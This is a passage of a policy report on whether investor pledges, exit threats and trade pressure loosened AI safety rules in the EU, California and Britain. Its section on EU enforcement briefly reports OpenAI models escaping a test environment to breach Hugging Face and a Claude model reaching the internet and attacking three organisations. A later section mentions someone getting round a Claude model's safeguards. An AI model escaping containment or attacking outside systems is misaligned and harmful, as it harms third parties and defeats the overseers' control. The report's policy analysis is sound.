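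If companies rarely move to escape rules that they can escape, they should be even less likely to move because of rules that apply wherever they go. But *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (Ederington, Levinson and Minier, 2005) found that the most polluting industries also tend to be the least mobile, which helps to explain why environmental rules have a small average effect. A planned data centre is more mobile than a steelworks, at least until construction starts, so the environmental studies may understate how its developer would respond to a rule that applied to the site itself, such as a limit on electricity use.

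### How much of Europe's €200 billion was new

Even a credible threat to withhold investment matters only if the investment depends on the condition. The €200 billion that the Commission announced in Paris combined €50 billion of public money with the €150 billion that investors had offered conditionally. Eighteen months later, outsiders could trace very little of it.

Less is known about the private capital. Warso and Keseru (2026), in *From Frameworks to Factories*, a report for the think tank Open Future, found that neither the Commission nor the participating companies had published any details of how they would distribute it. They attribute this partly to the initiative being new and partly to the conditions attached to the money.

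Spread evenly over five years, the €150 billion pledge is €30 billion a year. Warso puts venture funding for European AI companies at around $17.5 billion in 2025, or roughly €15 billion. If that funding stayed at its 2025 level, it would add up to about half of the pledge in five years, even if no investor responded to a change in the law. The comparison is rough, because many of those investors never joined the pledge, and the pledge covers more than venture capital. Warso also cites an estimate by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that total AI investment in the EU, including what companies spend on adopting AI, was about €257 billion in 2023. A year's share of the pledge is about 12 percent of that total, which ordinary growth in investment could supply.

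Public money is easier to follow, but little of it is firmly committed. The €50 billion includes a €20 billion facility for AI gigafactories, which Warso and Keseru describe as a political announcement without a finished legal or financial structure. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that the EU has since set aside €1 billion from its current budget, which the participating countries must at least match, and envisages another €4 billion if governments agree to it in the next long-term budget. The EU promises to buy computing time once the gigafactories are running but will not pay to build them, so the private partners have to finance construction, at an estimated €4–5 billion or more per site. The Commission expects to choose the first sites in early 2027.

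Some of the rest is relabelled existing funding. In 2018 the Commission set a goal of investing at least €1 billion a year in AI from two EU programmes. In April 2026 it presented €1 billion in funding calls, drawn mainly from the same two programmes, as a milestone. Warso attributes this to the fact that the Commission can only rearrange money that governments have already approved.

Nobody can therefore say how much of the €200 billion was new. The firm EU commitment is 0.5% of that total, and the private share could be anywhere from mostly new to mostly relabelled. A legislator who treated all €200 billion as money Europe would lose by keeping its rules would have overestimated both q and V.

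The gigafactory tender also uses conditionality in its traditional form, with the government setting conditions for companies. The EU requires that an organisation under European control coordinate each site, that the core technical work stay in the Union, and that bidders plan for European software. Consortia had until 12 November 2026 to bid. The response will show whether companies accept strict conditions when a government guarantees part of their revenue, but not what they would accept without the guarantee.

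### Venture funding since the AI Act

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. According to Warso, venture funding for European AI companies rose about 75 percent, from slightly above $10 billion in 2024 to about $17.5 billion in 2025, so the Act did not cause a collapse in European AI investment.

The Act could still have reduced investment. AI funding was booming in many countries, so Europe might have attracted more without the law. If funding would otherwise have doubled to $20 billion, the Act cost European companies $2.5 billion in 2025, even though the total grew by 75 percent. Also, few of the Act's duties applied that year. Its bans on certain uses started in February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models in August, but the high-risk duties, which affect the most start-ups, were still to come. Investors may have priced in those costs early, or they may have expected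 the EU to loosen the rules, as it later did. The staggered dates make the Act harder to study than the GDPR, which took effect on a single day.

A few very large deals can move the totals. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML reportedly invested €1.3 billion in the French AI developer Mistral in September 2025. If the 2025 figure includes that investment, the deal accounts for about a fifth of the year's increase. The totals also depend on which companies count as AI companies. Warso and Keseru searched two commercial databases for European AI companies founded since 2020 and found 8,036 in Crunchbase and 13,361 in Dealroom.

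Britain is the obvious comparison because the AI Act doesn't apply to its domestic market. According to the British government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan infographic*, British AI companies raised £3.3 billion in 2024 and £6.0 billion in 2025, a rise of 82 percent. If Warso's European figure includes Britain, as such figures often do, investment in the rest of Europe grew by roughly two-thirds. Investment grew faster in Britain, as one would expect if the Act deterred some investors. However, the figures come from different sources with different definitions, and one more deal the size of ASML's in either place would change the result. British companies that sell in the EU also have to comply with the Act, so Britain is a flawed comparison group for the same reason the United States was in the GDPR study.

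## Private pledges and threats to leave in the EU and California

Officials can give way to an investor even when strict rules drive away little investment, because they act on the losses they fear. The EU is a useful case because investors there publicly stated a condition, and legislators loosened the AI Act about 17 months later. California is a useful comparison because companies there warned that they would leave, while the investors in Paris offered to come.

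### A condition inside the Commission's headline figure

The Paris pledge of February 2025 came from the EU AI Champions Initiative. More than 60 European companies, including Airbus, Volkswagen and Mistral, backed the initiative, while more than 20 investors, including Blackstone, KKR and EQT, pledged the €150 billion. The announcement, reprinted by Electronic Specifier, has a heading that describes the money as "earmarked", but the text says only that the investors "stand ready to spend" it once Europe meets their condition.

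The announcement doesn't mention the AI Act. The closest it comes to a list of demands is six recommendations from a General Catalyst report. One is to streamline "more than 100 tech-focused laws", and others concern data sharing, energy planning and public understanding of AI. None covers testing frontier models or reporting incidents, although the initiative as a whole did ask for a "drastically simplified" framework for AI.

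On 11 February the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, launched InvestAI and said that European funds would "top up" the private pledges, according to Fortune (2025). The Commission counted the conditional money in its own €200 billion total, which gave it a reason to keep the investors happy, because without them the total would shrink to €50 billion. Warso thinks the Commission also used the investors' support to strengthen its own case for deregulation. Both could be true, and in either case the officials were not simply giving in to outside pressure.

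On the same day, the Commission adopted its 2025 work programme, which announced the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive it had proposed in 2022. The directive would have made it easier for victims to get evidence from companies and, in some cases, let courts presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission's stated reason was "no foreseeable agreement" among the legislators. Axel Voss, the German conservative who was steering the directive through the European Parliament, blamed the Commission and said the withdrawal would benefit only big technology companies.

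The directive was a borderline AI safety rule because it dealt with compensation after harm, though a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. Its withdrawal was only a partial loss, since the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, makes software makers liable for defective products. Several governments had doubted that a second liability law was necessary, and those doubts are enough to explain the withdrawal without the pledge.

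### The request for a pause

On 3 July 2025 the heads of nearly 50 companies sent the Commission a letter asking for a two-year "clock-stop" on the AI Act, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. The EU AI Champions Initiative, which had announced the pledge, published the letter on its website, where it now lists 58 signatories.

The signatories wanted the pause to cover the duties for high-risk uses, due in August 2026, and those for general-purpose models, due a month after the letter. They complained of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex" regulations and noted that the code of practice for general-purpose models was still missing.

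The letter doesn't mention the €150 billion and says only that a postponement would send investors "a strong signal". None of the ten investors named in the February announcement signed it, although Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, who heads General Catalyst's European business, signed on behalf of the initiative. Most of the other signatories run companies that use AI or sell software built on it. This is ordinary lobbying by firms that would have to comply. The investors did not use this obvious opportunity to remind Europe of their condition.

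The Commission refused the next day. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists, "There is no stop the clock," and said there would be no grace period or pause (Reuters, *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says*, 2025). His reason was that the law set the deadlines, which is correct, but the Commission can propose a new law.

The Commission had already been considering a delay. In June, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had said she would not rule out postponing parts of the Act if the technical standards were late, and the signatories welcomed the "recent discussions" about a delay. So the Commission was probably refusing only to pause the whole Act, and it kept to that. It published the code of practice a week after the letter, and the duties for general-purpose models started on schedule on 2 August. Mistral, whose chief executive had signed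 the letter, also signed the code.

### What the Omnibus changed

The European Commission proposed the postponement on 19 November in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission wanted the high-risk duties to start some months after it confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, and no later than the dates in the final law. Companies would not have known the starting date until the Commission gave that confirmation.

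Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, reached a deal on 7 May 2026 that made the proposal stricter in several places. They replaced the floating start with fixed dates. The Commission had wanted to abolish the duty to register systems that a provider exempts from the high-risk category, but the deal kept it in a simpler form. The Commission had also wanted to hand companies' staff-training duty over to governments, but the deal kept a weaker version for companies. Parliament and the Council also added the ban on sexual deepfakes after a scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI.

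Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Digital Policy Alert's timeline shows that the Council adopted it on 29 June. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that legislators had separated it from a larger package on data and privacy law so that it could take effect before the high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August. It took effect six days before that date.

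The table shows what happened to each group of duties.

| Duty under the AI Act | What the Omnibus did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | Kept the duties and their dates | Left alone |
| Bans on certain uses | Kept the existing bans and added sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material | Tightened |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, education and policing | Moved the start from August 2026 to December 2027 | Delayed by 16 months |
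| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | Moved the start from August 2027 to August 2028 | Delayed by 12 months |
| Marking of AI-generated content | Gave systems already on the market until December 2026 | Delayed by 4 months for those systems |
| Other transparency duties | Kept nearly all of them, with their August 2026 start | Left alone |
| Staff training in AI | Companies have to support it but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level | Diluted |
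| "Safety components", which make a product's AI high-risk | Excluded systems that only assist users or improve performance, unless their failure endangers people or property | Diluted |
| AI in machinery | Moved from the Act's own high-risk duties to machinery law | Depends on the rules still to come |
| Paperwork and fines for smaller firms | Extended existing relief to somewhat larger companies | Diluted |

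The Commission has to add corresponding safety requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by August 2028. If it does this well, the move will reduce protection only slightly.

The delay to the high-risk duties will still matter after the duties begin, because the Act mostly exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market by then, unless their makers change the design significantly. According to the preamble of the European Union regulation, a maker who has sold one unit of a system before the cut-off can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements. A hiring tool launched in 2027 can therefore avoid the duties until its design changes significantly, whereas under the original date it would have had to comply at launch. The exemption may not last long for most software makers, because they update their products often, but it gives them a reason to avoid a redesign.

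The Omnibus gave developers of frontier models almost nothing. It removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice for general-purpose models through a formal legal act, but legislators explained that such codes have limited legal effect. It also set out how the AI Office can inspect premises and impose fines when it supervises AI systems. The signatories of the July letter had asked for a 24-month delay to the duties on both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. They got 16 months for most high-risk uses, 12 for products and none for general-purpose models.

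### Enforcement and the OpenAI and Anthropic cases

The Commission already faced an awkward case when its power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models broke out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

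In October the Commission sent both companies requests for information about the breaches, including whether they affected organisations in the EU. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, summarises a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission's spokesperson would confirm only that it was assessing the replies.

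The Commission may not have a strong legal case, because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. As of October, lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered them (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

If the Commission opens the cases, that will be good evidence that fear of losing American investment has not stopped it from acting. If it doesn't, outsiders will struggle to tell why, because the research exemption is a legitimate reason to hold back but could also be a convenient excuse. The Commission's internal legal advice would help show which it was, but the Commission rarely publishes that advice.

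### Did the pledge loosen the Act?

Saari's argument about the inversion of conditionality, published in *Competition & Change* in 2026, gives the strongest reason to suspect that it did. The EU wants to depend less on foreign technology, but it lacks the public money to build its own AI industry. It therefore needs private financiers whose goals fit its strategy, and they "may attach conditions for their cooperation", in the words Warso quotes. Saari concludes that the EU accepts "a reduction in autonomy" in its politics at home in exchange for independence abroad.

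Warso adds that decisions are moving from legislatures to places that are harder for outsiders to observe. Lobbyists influence legislation too, but legislatures leave a record of drafts, amendments and votes. Few such records show how the Commission decided on AI gigafactories or their budget.

The argument fits the pledge well. The financiers stated a condition, the Commission mentioned their money in its headline, and the law became looser. Saari's wording also brings out an irony, because several of the named investors, such as Blackstone and KKR, are American. But "may attach" describes only what financiers can do. Showing that the condition had an effect would require ruling out at least four other explanations for the Omnibus.

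Legislators said they approved the delay because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, and that reason fits what they did better than the pledge does. The European standards bodies were originally due to finish by April 2025 and missed that date by a wide margin. Legislators postponed the duties that depended on the standards but not those for general-purpose models, which relied on a code of practice that was ready.

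However, many of the experts who write the standards work for companies that have to follow them, so industry had some influence over them. The Commission could have filled the gap with its own specifications, as the Act allows, but it was late with those too. The missing standards also can't explain why legislators narrowed the definition of a safety component or softened the training duty.

Worry about Europe's competitiveness predated the Paris pledge. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on the European economy in September 2024, five months before the pledge. It criticised the EU for having around 100 laws on technology, and almost the same number appears in the investors' announcement. The companies cited Draghi in July 2025, and two months later he called for a pause on the high-risk rules. His report estimated that Europe needed €750–800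 billion in extra investment a year. The pledge, at €30 billion a year, would have supplied about 4 percent of that even if all of it had been new.

The Carnegie Endowment reported in May 2025 that some critics went further and argued that the EU's attachment to rules was itself driving away investment and talent. An official who believed this would loosen the Act to attract investors in general, whatever the Paris group did, so a broad belief about q had the same effect as a specific threat would have had. The Council defended the final law on similar grounds, calling it a step towards "a more competitive European Union" in a statement published in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. Legislators therefore justified the law by late standards in the legal text and by competitiveness in public.

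Member state governments, unlike investors, vote on EU laws. In June 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called the AI rules confusing and asked for a pause. When the Commission refused a pause in July, Reuters noted pressure from several countries. The day before the Commission published its proposal, France and Germany called for a one-year delay to the high-risk rules. With both in favour, some postponement was very likely.

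**American pressure.** Vice President JD Vance warned in a speech at the Paris summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and the US government objected to the draft code of practice in the spring of 2025. Tariff negotiations that summer gave it another way to apply pressure. But the duties American developers disliked most, those on general-purpose models, survived. American pressure is therefore a weak explanation for the content of the Omnibus, though it may have made Europeans more willing to reopen the Act.

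The timing also counts against the pledge as the main cause. The Commission's simplification drive predates the offer, and Agence Europe reported in its coverage of the Paris launch that the Commission already had three packages planned for 2025. The condition also did not change between July 2025, when the Commission refused a general pause, and November, when it proposed to delay the high-risk duties, so it can't explain the shift. By November, the standards were still unfinished, and Draghi, and then France and Germany, had asked for a delay.

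The Omnibus would very probably have passed in much the same form without the pledge. The pledge may have helped make simplification respectable, and it might have influenced smaller changes such as the relief for mid-sized companies, many of which have private equity owners, but there is no direct evidence for either effect. This judgement could change with records of the Paris meetings between chief executives and heads of government, or an announcement from the investors that the Omnibus had met their condition and they were releasing the money. The case against an effect is stronger for frontier models, since legislators turned down a direct request.

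### Altman's remark in London

The best-known threat to leave the EU came before the AI Act was passed. On 24 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply with the planned law but would stop operating in Europe if it couldn't. He worried that the draft might put ChatGPT in the high-risk category. Thierry Breton, then the commissioner in charge, replied publicly that blackmail was pointless. On 26 May Altman wrote that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and had "no plans to leave".

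The remark was conditional on OpenAI being unable, rather than unwilling, to comply. But officials and journalists took it as a threat, and Altman's quick retreat showed how little the company wanted to carry it out. Moving its offices would not have exempted OpenAI from the Act, so carrying out the threat would have meant giving up its European customers.

The timing allows a rough test of the threat's effect. On 11 May, before the remark, two committees of the European Parliament voted to add duties for developers of "foundation models", the large models on which products such as ChatGPT are built. The full Parliament confirmed these duties on 14 June, three weeks after the remark. So the threat did not persuade the legislators it was most plainly aimed at to drop the duties.

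Quieter methods achieved more than threats to leave. In 2022 OpenAI argued to European officials that general-purpose systems should not automatically count as high-risk, as *Time* revealed in June 2023, and the final Act follows that approach. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy asked for foundation models to be governed by codes of conduct instead of binding duties. France and Germany each had a national developer to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. The Act imposed binding duties anyway, but reserved the strictest for the most powerful models. Companies that were never going to leave the EU may have had the most influence over this part of the law.

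Companies sometimes withhold products. In spring 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about a month after the data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI restored access after improving its privacy notices and age checks. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Both disputes were mainly about personal data. They show that a threat to withhold one product is more credible than a threat to leave a market entirely, and Italy's experience suggests that a regulator that holds firm may get a better product back.

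### SB 1047 and SB 53

California's legislature considered a stricter safety law, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required a company that spent more than $100 million training a very large model to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire an independent auditor every year. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused catastrophic harm.

In August 2024 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Bloomberg reported around the same time that OpenAI had paused talks about expanding its San Francisco offices because of uncertainty over California regulation. Several Democratic members of Congress from California also warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or stop releasing models in the state. Wiener answered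 that the bill applied to anyone doing business in California, so a company could not avoid it by moving its head office.

Wiener was right about the law, but a governor also has to worry about income tax and jobs. California would lose both if engineers moved to Texas, even if the rule still applied to their employer. Companies may also leave out of irritation, or because they expect the next law to be worse. Arguments that rely only on a rule's legal reach don't account for these risks.

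Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. A few days earlier he had spoken of its possible "chilling effect", especially on developers who publish their models openly. In his veto message he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But his main objection was that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how they were used, and could give the public a false sense of security while smaller models did comparable damage. A governor worried about losing AI companies would want to give a reason like this, but the objection is also serious, and many researchers shared it.

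After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to propose a better approach. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. Wiener built SB 53 on these ideas, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The law has no audit or shutdown requirement, and it limits fines to $1 million per violation.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
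|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly independent audit | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | No |
| Special grounds to sue over catastrophic harm | Yes | No |

If the warnings about leaving influenced Newsom, their effect was to delay a law by a year and remove its most demanding parts. But the companies also lobbied, members of Congress opposed the bill, and the experts preferred to begin with transparency, so the exit threats alone don't explain the outcome. The warnings were much quieter in 2025. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it, and OpenAI and Meta spoke well of it afterwards. Companies had little reason to threaten to leave over SB 53, because it mostly requires them to publish what they already do.

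OpenAI's next dispute with California supports the same conclusion. In September 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving the state if officials blocked its plan to restructure as a more conventional company. OpenAI denied having plans to move. The following month the attorney general, Rob Bonta, let the restructuring go ahead on terms that included a safety committee with power over model releases. Altman then wrote that OpenAI had told Bonta it would not threaten to leave if the state sued. Because California could block the restructuring, it was able to get safety commitments from a company that had reportedly considered leaving.

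### AI companies that ask for regulation

Some AI companies want more safety rules, which is an obvious objection to the idea that investors weaken them. Anthropic told Newsom in August 2024 that the amended SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Musk, whose xAI would have had to comply, also said California should probably pass it. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went much further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposes a general pause but wants a binding law for frontier developers that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block dangerous training runs. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

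Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had supported Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown in September. But David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The charge is that the leading companies want rules they can afford and smaller rivals can't.

Outside testing and resident evaluators cost money, and a government that can block training runs may end up protecting the companies that have already finished theirs. But Amodei's rules would apply to frontier developers, including Anthropic, and a compulsory wait hurts whoever is ahead, particularly if foreign competitors don't have to observe it. Legislators can ask whether each duty would prevent harm, and exempt small companies where it wouldn't, without deciding whether Amodei is sincere. Sacks, a government adviser, also wanted less regulation than a company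 that would have to obey it, which is the opposite of the usual picture of investment conditionality.

This objection has limits, however. The Paris investors were mostly funds that own ordinary companies, and the signatories of the July letter mostly use AI that others have built, so their interests differ from those of a frontier developer. A developer can also sincerely want a rule that binds all its competitors while resisting the same rule in one state or country, where it would burden the developer but not its rivals elsewhere. Altman recommended to the US Senate on 16 May 2023 that the government license the most powerful models, and he made the remark about leaving Europe eight days later.

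## Investment and trade deals between governments

The Paris investors could offer Europe only money. A government that wants another country to change a rule can also raise or lower tariffs, grant or refuse export licences for AI chips, and encourage its companies to invest, all in the same negotiation. In the earlier example, officials would give up a €50 million testing rule for a €200 million campus only if they believed q was above 0.25. If a tariff cut worth €1 billion to exporters is at stake instead, they need only believe q is above 0.05. Officials may then give up a technology rule to increase car exports, though no technology investor asked them to.

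The second Trump administration has used tariffs against other countries' digital rules. Kirkwood describes a presidential memorandum threatening to investigate taxes and regulations that "discriminate" against American companies, and to answer them with tariffs. On 27 June 2025, Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax. Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due. Four months later, Trump broke off the talks again, this time over a television advertisement. Canada therefore gained little from the concession, but the episode showed that tariff pressure can remove a digital rule within days.

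### The Technology Prosperity Deal

Trump and the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, signed the Technology Prosperity Deal during Trump's state visit in September 2025. It is a memorandum of understanding, a statement of intent that neither country can enforce in court. The AI part mostly covers research and testing. According to the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom*, Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would share methods for measuring AI models and exchange staff. The two governments would also run a joint programme on AI for science. The deal also covers nuclear energy and quantum computing.

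Kirkwood adds that the deal covers exports of data centres and AI models, joint development of standards, and "aligning policy". Policy alignment could mean lighter rules, and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, presented the deal as a way to advance "pro-innovation policies worldwide". But neither account mentions a British AI safety rule that has to change. Britain had no frontier AI law, so the deal could at most discourage a future one.

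American companies promised £31 billion alongside the memorandum, but not as part of it. The governments' promise to cooperate and the companies' promise to invest did not formally depend on each other. Starmer's government had no legal claim on the companies, which is one reason it could do so little when OpenAI paused Stargate UK.

The memorandum did contain a condition, but it concerned trade. The memorandum depended on "substantive progress" towards the Economic Prosperity Deal, according to ITPro's *UK's 'Tech Prosperity Deal' with US hits rocky ground*. That trade deal, which the two countries had reached in May 2025, set a baseline American tariff of 10 percent on most British goods, cut the higher tariffs Trump had announced on cars and aircraft parts, and opened markets for farm products, according to BritishAmerican Business' *The US UK Technology Prosperity Deal*. The two countries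 also promised to negotiate "an ambitious set of digital trade provisions", which *Delivering on the prosperity deal for digital*, from the technology industry publication Disruptive Competition Project, quotes with approval.

In December 2025 the United States paused its technology deal with Britain over disputes about Britain's digital services tax, its Online Safety Act and its food standards, which keep out some American farm products. The pause linked the work of two AI testing institutes to arguments about food and tax. The digital services tax takes 2 percent of what large search engines, social media companies and online marketplaces earn from British users, and raises about £800 million a year, according to ITPro. The Online Safety Act requires platforms to protect users from harmful content. None of the three is an AI safety rule as this report defines the term.

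The testing work seems to have continued despite the pause. In 2026 the AI Security Institute was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, according to the Carnegie Endowment. American companies decide who gets early access, and they evidently didn't need an active memorandum to grant it.

Talks on the deal restarted in February 2026, but Kirkwood reports that they were still stuck on the tax and online safety in October. Andy Burnham, who replaced Starmer as prime minister in 2026, has offered to "discuss" the tax, apparently with the idea of replacing it once a global scheme exists. Washington has threatened 100 percent tariffs on countries that introduce such taxes. The two governments have also made progress outside the deal. In September 2026 they announced an agreement on AI for defence (Koopman, *Burnham and Trump strike UK-US defence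 AI deal*, 2026) and others on fusion energy, which the deal also covers (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, *UK and US fusion strike partnership to accelerate clean energy*, 2026).

As of October 2026, Britain had kept both its tax and the Online Safety Act despite a year of US pressure. Starmer's government nearly traded the tax for lower tariffs, so British resistance may not last. But if the United States could not quickly get Britain to drop the rules it openly complained about, the deal is a weak explanation for the absence of a rule it never mentioned.

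### Britain's postponed AI bill

The better evidence of American influence on Britain's AI bill dates from before the deal. In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. After it won, ministers said they would legislate in 2025. In February 2025 *The Guardian*, citing Labour sources, reported that ministers had expected to publish the bill before Christmas but had put it off until at least the summer. The sources said ministers wanted to align with the Trump administration and worried that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Two weeks earlier, Britain and the United States had both declined to sign the declaration at the Paris summit.

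Such testimony is rare, but the sources were anonymous, and people who wanted the bill had a motive to blame Washington for its absence. The government said it was still committed to legislation. The sources described the bill as far from finished, with no firm proposals, so some delay was likely under any American president.

In June 2025 ministers gave another reason for the delay, indicating that they wanted a broader bill that would also cover copyright and take at least another year. In December the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, all but confirmed that there would be no bill, according to Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025). More than 100 members of Parliament and peers were calling for one at the time (Hersey, 2025, *More than 100 UK lawmakers call for AI regulation*).

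If the government dropped the bill to please Washington, it got no visible reward, because the United States paused the technology deal that same month. Ministers hoped to deal with some AI harms through the Online Safety Act instead. That was a strange choice for a country anxious to please Trump, since the act was one of the laws the Americans most disliked.

The government's principled reason is that regulators should deal with AI where people use it. For example, a medical regulator would check a diagnostic tool, and a financial regulator would check a lending model. Baroness Lloyd, a minister, described this as regulating AI "at the point of use". This is a reasonable way to handle a biased lending model, but it works less well for a model that can find security holes in any software, because no sector regulator is responsible for the model itself. oliritchie's *Burnham should regulate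 AI at the model level* makes this argument for mandatory testing before release, and adds that most frontier companies have already accepted voluntary principles that could largely serve as the rules.

Narayan, the AI minister, has other reasons, chiefly copyright and Britain's shortage of data centres, but neither does much to protect Britain from a model trained abroad, for example in Texas.

Washington and fear of losing investment both probably contributed to the delay in early 2025. The later decisions are harder to attribute to either, because by then the UK government had tied the bill to copyright, the most contentious technology question in British politics, and that alone could have stopped it. A draft bill from late 2024 or the civil service advice on it would help settle the matter.

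Ministers have since considered narrower powers. In September 2026 they were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*). In October Narayan told Parliament that the government was considering how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could cover reporting of near misses and the risk of losing control of AI systems (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*).

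The government then tabled a clause that would go much further, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical comment piece. If an energy company used an AI model, the government could treat the model's developer as a critical supplier, wherever it was based. The government could then inspect the developer, require it to test its models, and impose sanctions if it refused. The power would be discretionary and linked to essential services, unlike a duty to have every frontier model tested before release. Still, the proposal suggests that the government was not simply doing whatever American companies wanted.

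### Reynolds and the fear of losing access

On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave the BBC a different reason for not making independent testing compulsory. He said Britain would be worse off if it took a legal step and "lost access to the frontier models" as a result (Constantin 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). Britain needs those models to find and repair weaknesses in its computer systems before attackers exploit them. Reynolds also said that no single country could pass such a law alone, and that having rules with nobody to regulate is as bad as having players with no rules.

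If a company cancels a data centre in Britain, the country loses construction work, taxes and some jobs, but its hospitals and banks can still use the company's models from servers elsewhere. If the company withholds a model instead, every hospital and bank in the country loses access to it, even if the data centre keeps running. V is therefore potentially much larger when a company withholds a model, but q should be smaller for models on general sale, because the company would lose its British customers.

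The word "access" also covers both the ordinary sale of a finished model and the AI Security Institute's testing of models before release, and the incentives in the two cases are very different. Developers allow the testing voluntarily and can end it with almost no loss to themselves. Officials fear that a new regulator would put this testing at risk, according to a *Guardian* report that Constantin cites. That seems more realistic than OpenAI closing its British business. Narayan told Parliament in October that ministers had spent weeks talking to the labs and the American government to keep the institute's early access, and that the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

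There is good evidence on how often companies withhold finished models. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It counts 7 percent of releases, about 26 models, as delayed or missing in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 percent in the EU. Britain never waited for the model that was the world's most capable at the time. The EU waited 71 days for one, the web version of Claude 3 Opus, though developers there could use the model through their own software from the first day.

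The researchers tentatively attribute 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases in their data to regulation. However, these rules mainly concerned data protection, particularly the use of personal data in training, and the researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release. Meta accounts for a disproportionate share, with about 15 percent of its models late or missing in Britain and about 26 percent in the EU. In the first five months of 2026, every model that the four companies released publicly reached both markets without delay.

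Smith cites the 7 percent figure as proof that regulatory friction is already depriving Britain of access to frontier models. That is true of some models, but the figure covers eight years and mostly reflects the effect of privacy law, so it provides little evidence about a testing rule. The study also has a gap that favours Reynolds. Its data end before August 2026, when the EU gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, so companies had not yet faced a regulator who could fine them for a badly tested model. Repeating the count for the twelve months after that date would most directly test Reynolds's claim.

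Britain has already lost access to advanced AI models once, because of American restrictions rather than British rules. After someone found a way around a Claude model's safeguards, the American government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate users by nationality, so it switched off two models for everyone, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Britain asked for an exemption but did not get one. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* suggests that American national security concerns may now be a bigger obstacle to access for European users than regulation.

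This episode supports either side. It shows that Britain could give up a testing law and still lose access to the models. But it also shows that Washington can cut off that access, which makes it more dangerous to pass a law that Washington resents. If losing access is the real worry, Reynolds has more reason to fear the American government than the companies, because a government loses much less by banning exports than a company loses by leaving a rich market.

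Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, gave the most direct reply, arguing that Parliament can still set the terms for AI that companies sell in Britain. In November, his committee had published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), in which it listed ten gaps in Britain's AI safety framework, including the lack of any legal power to get access to a model, require incident reports, or stop a release. The committee also pointed out that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither early access nor any action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety.

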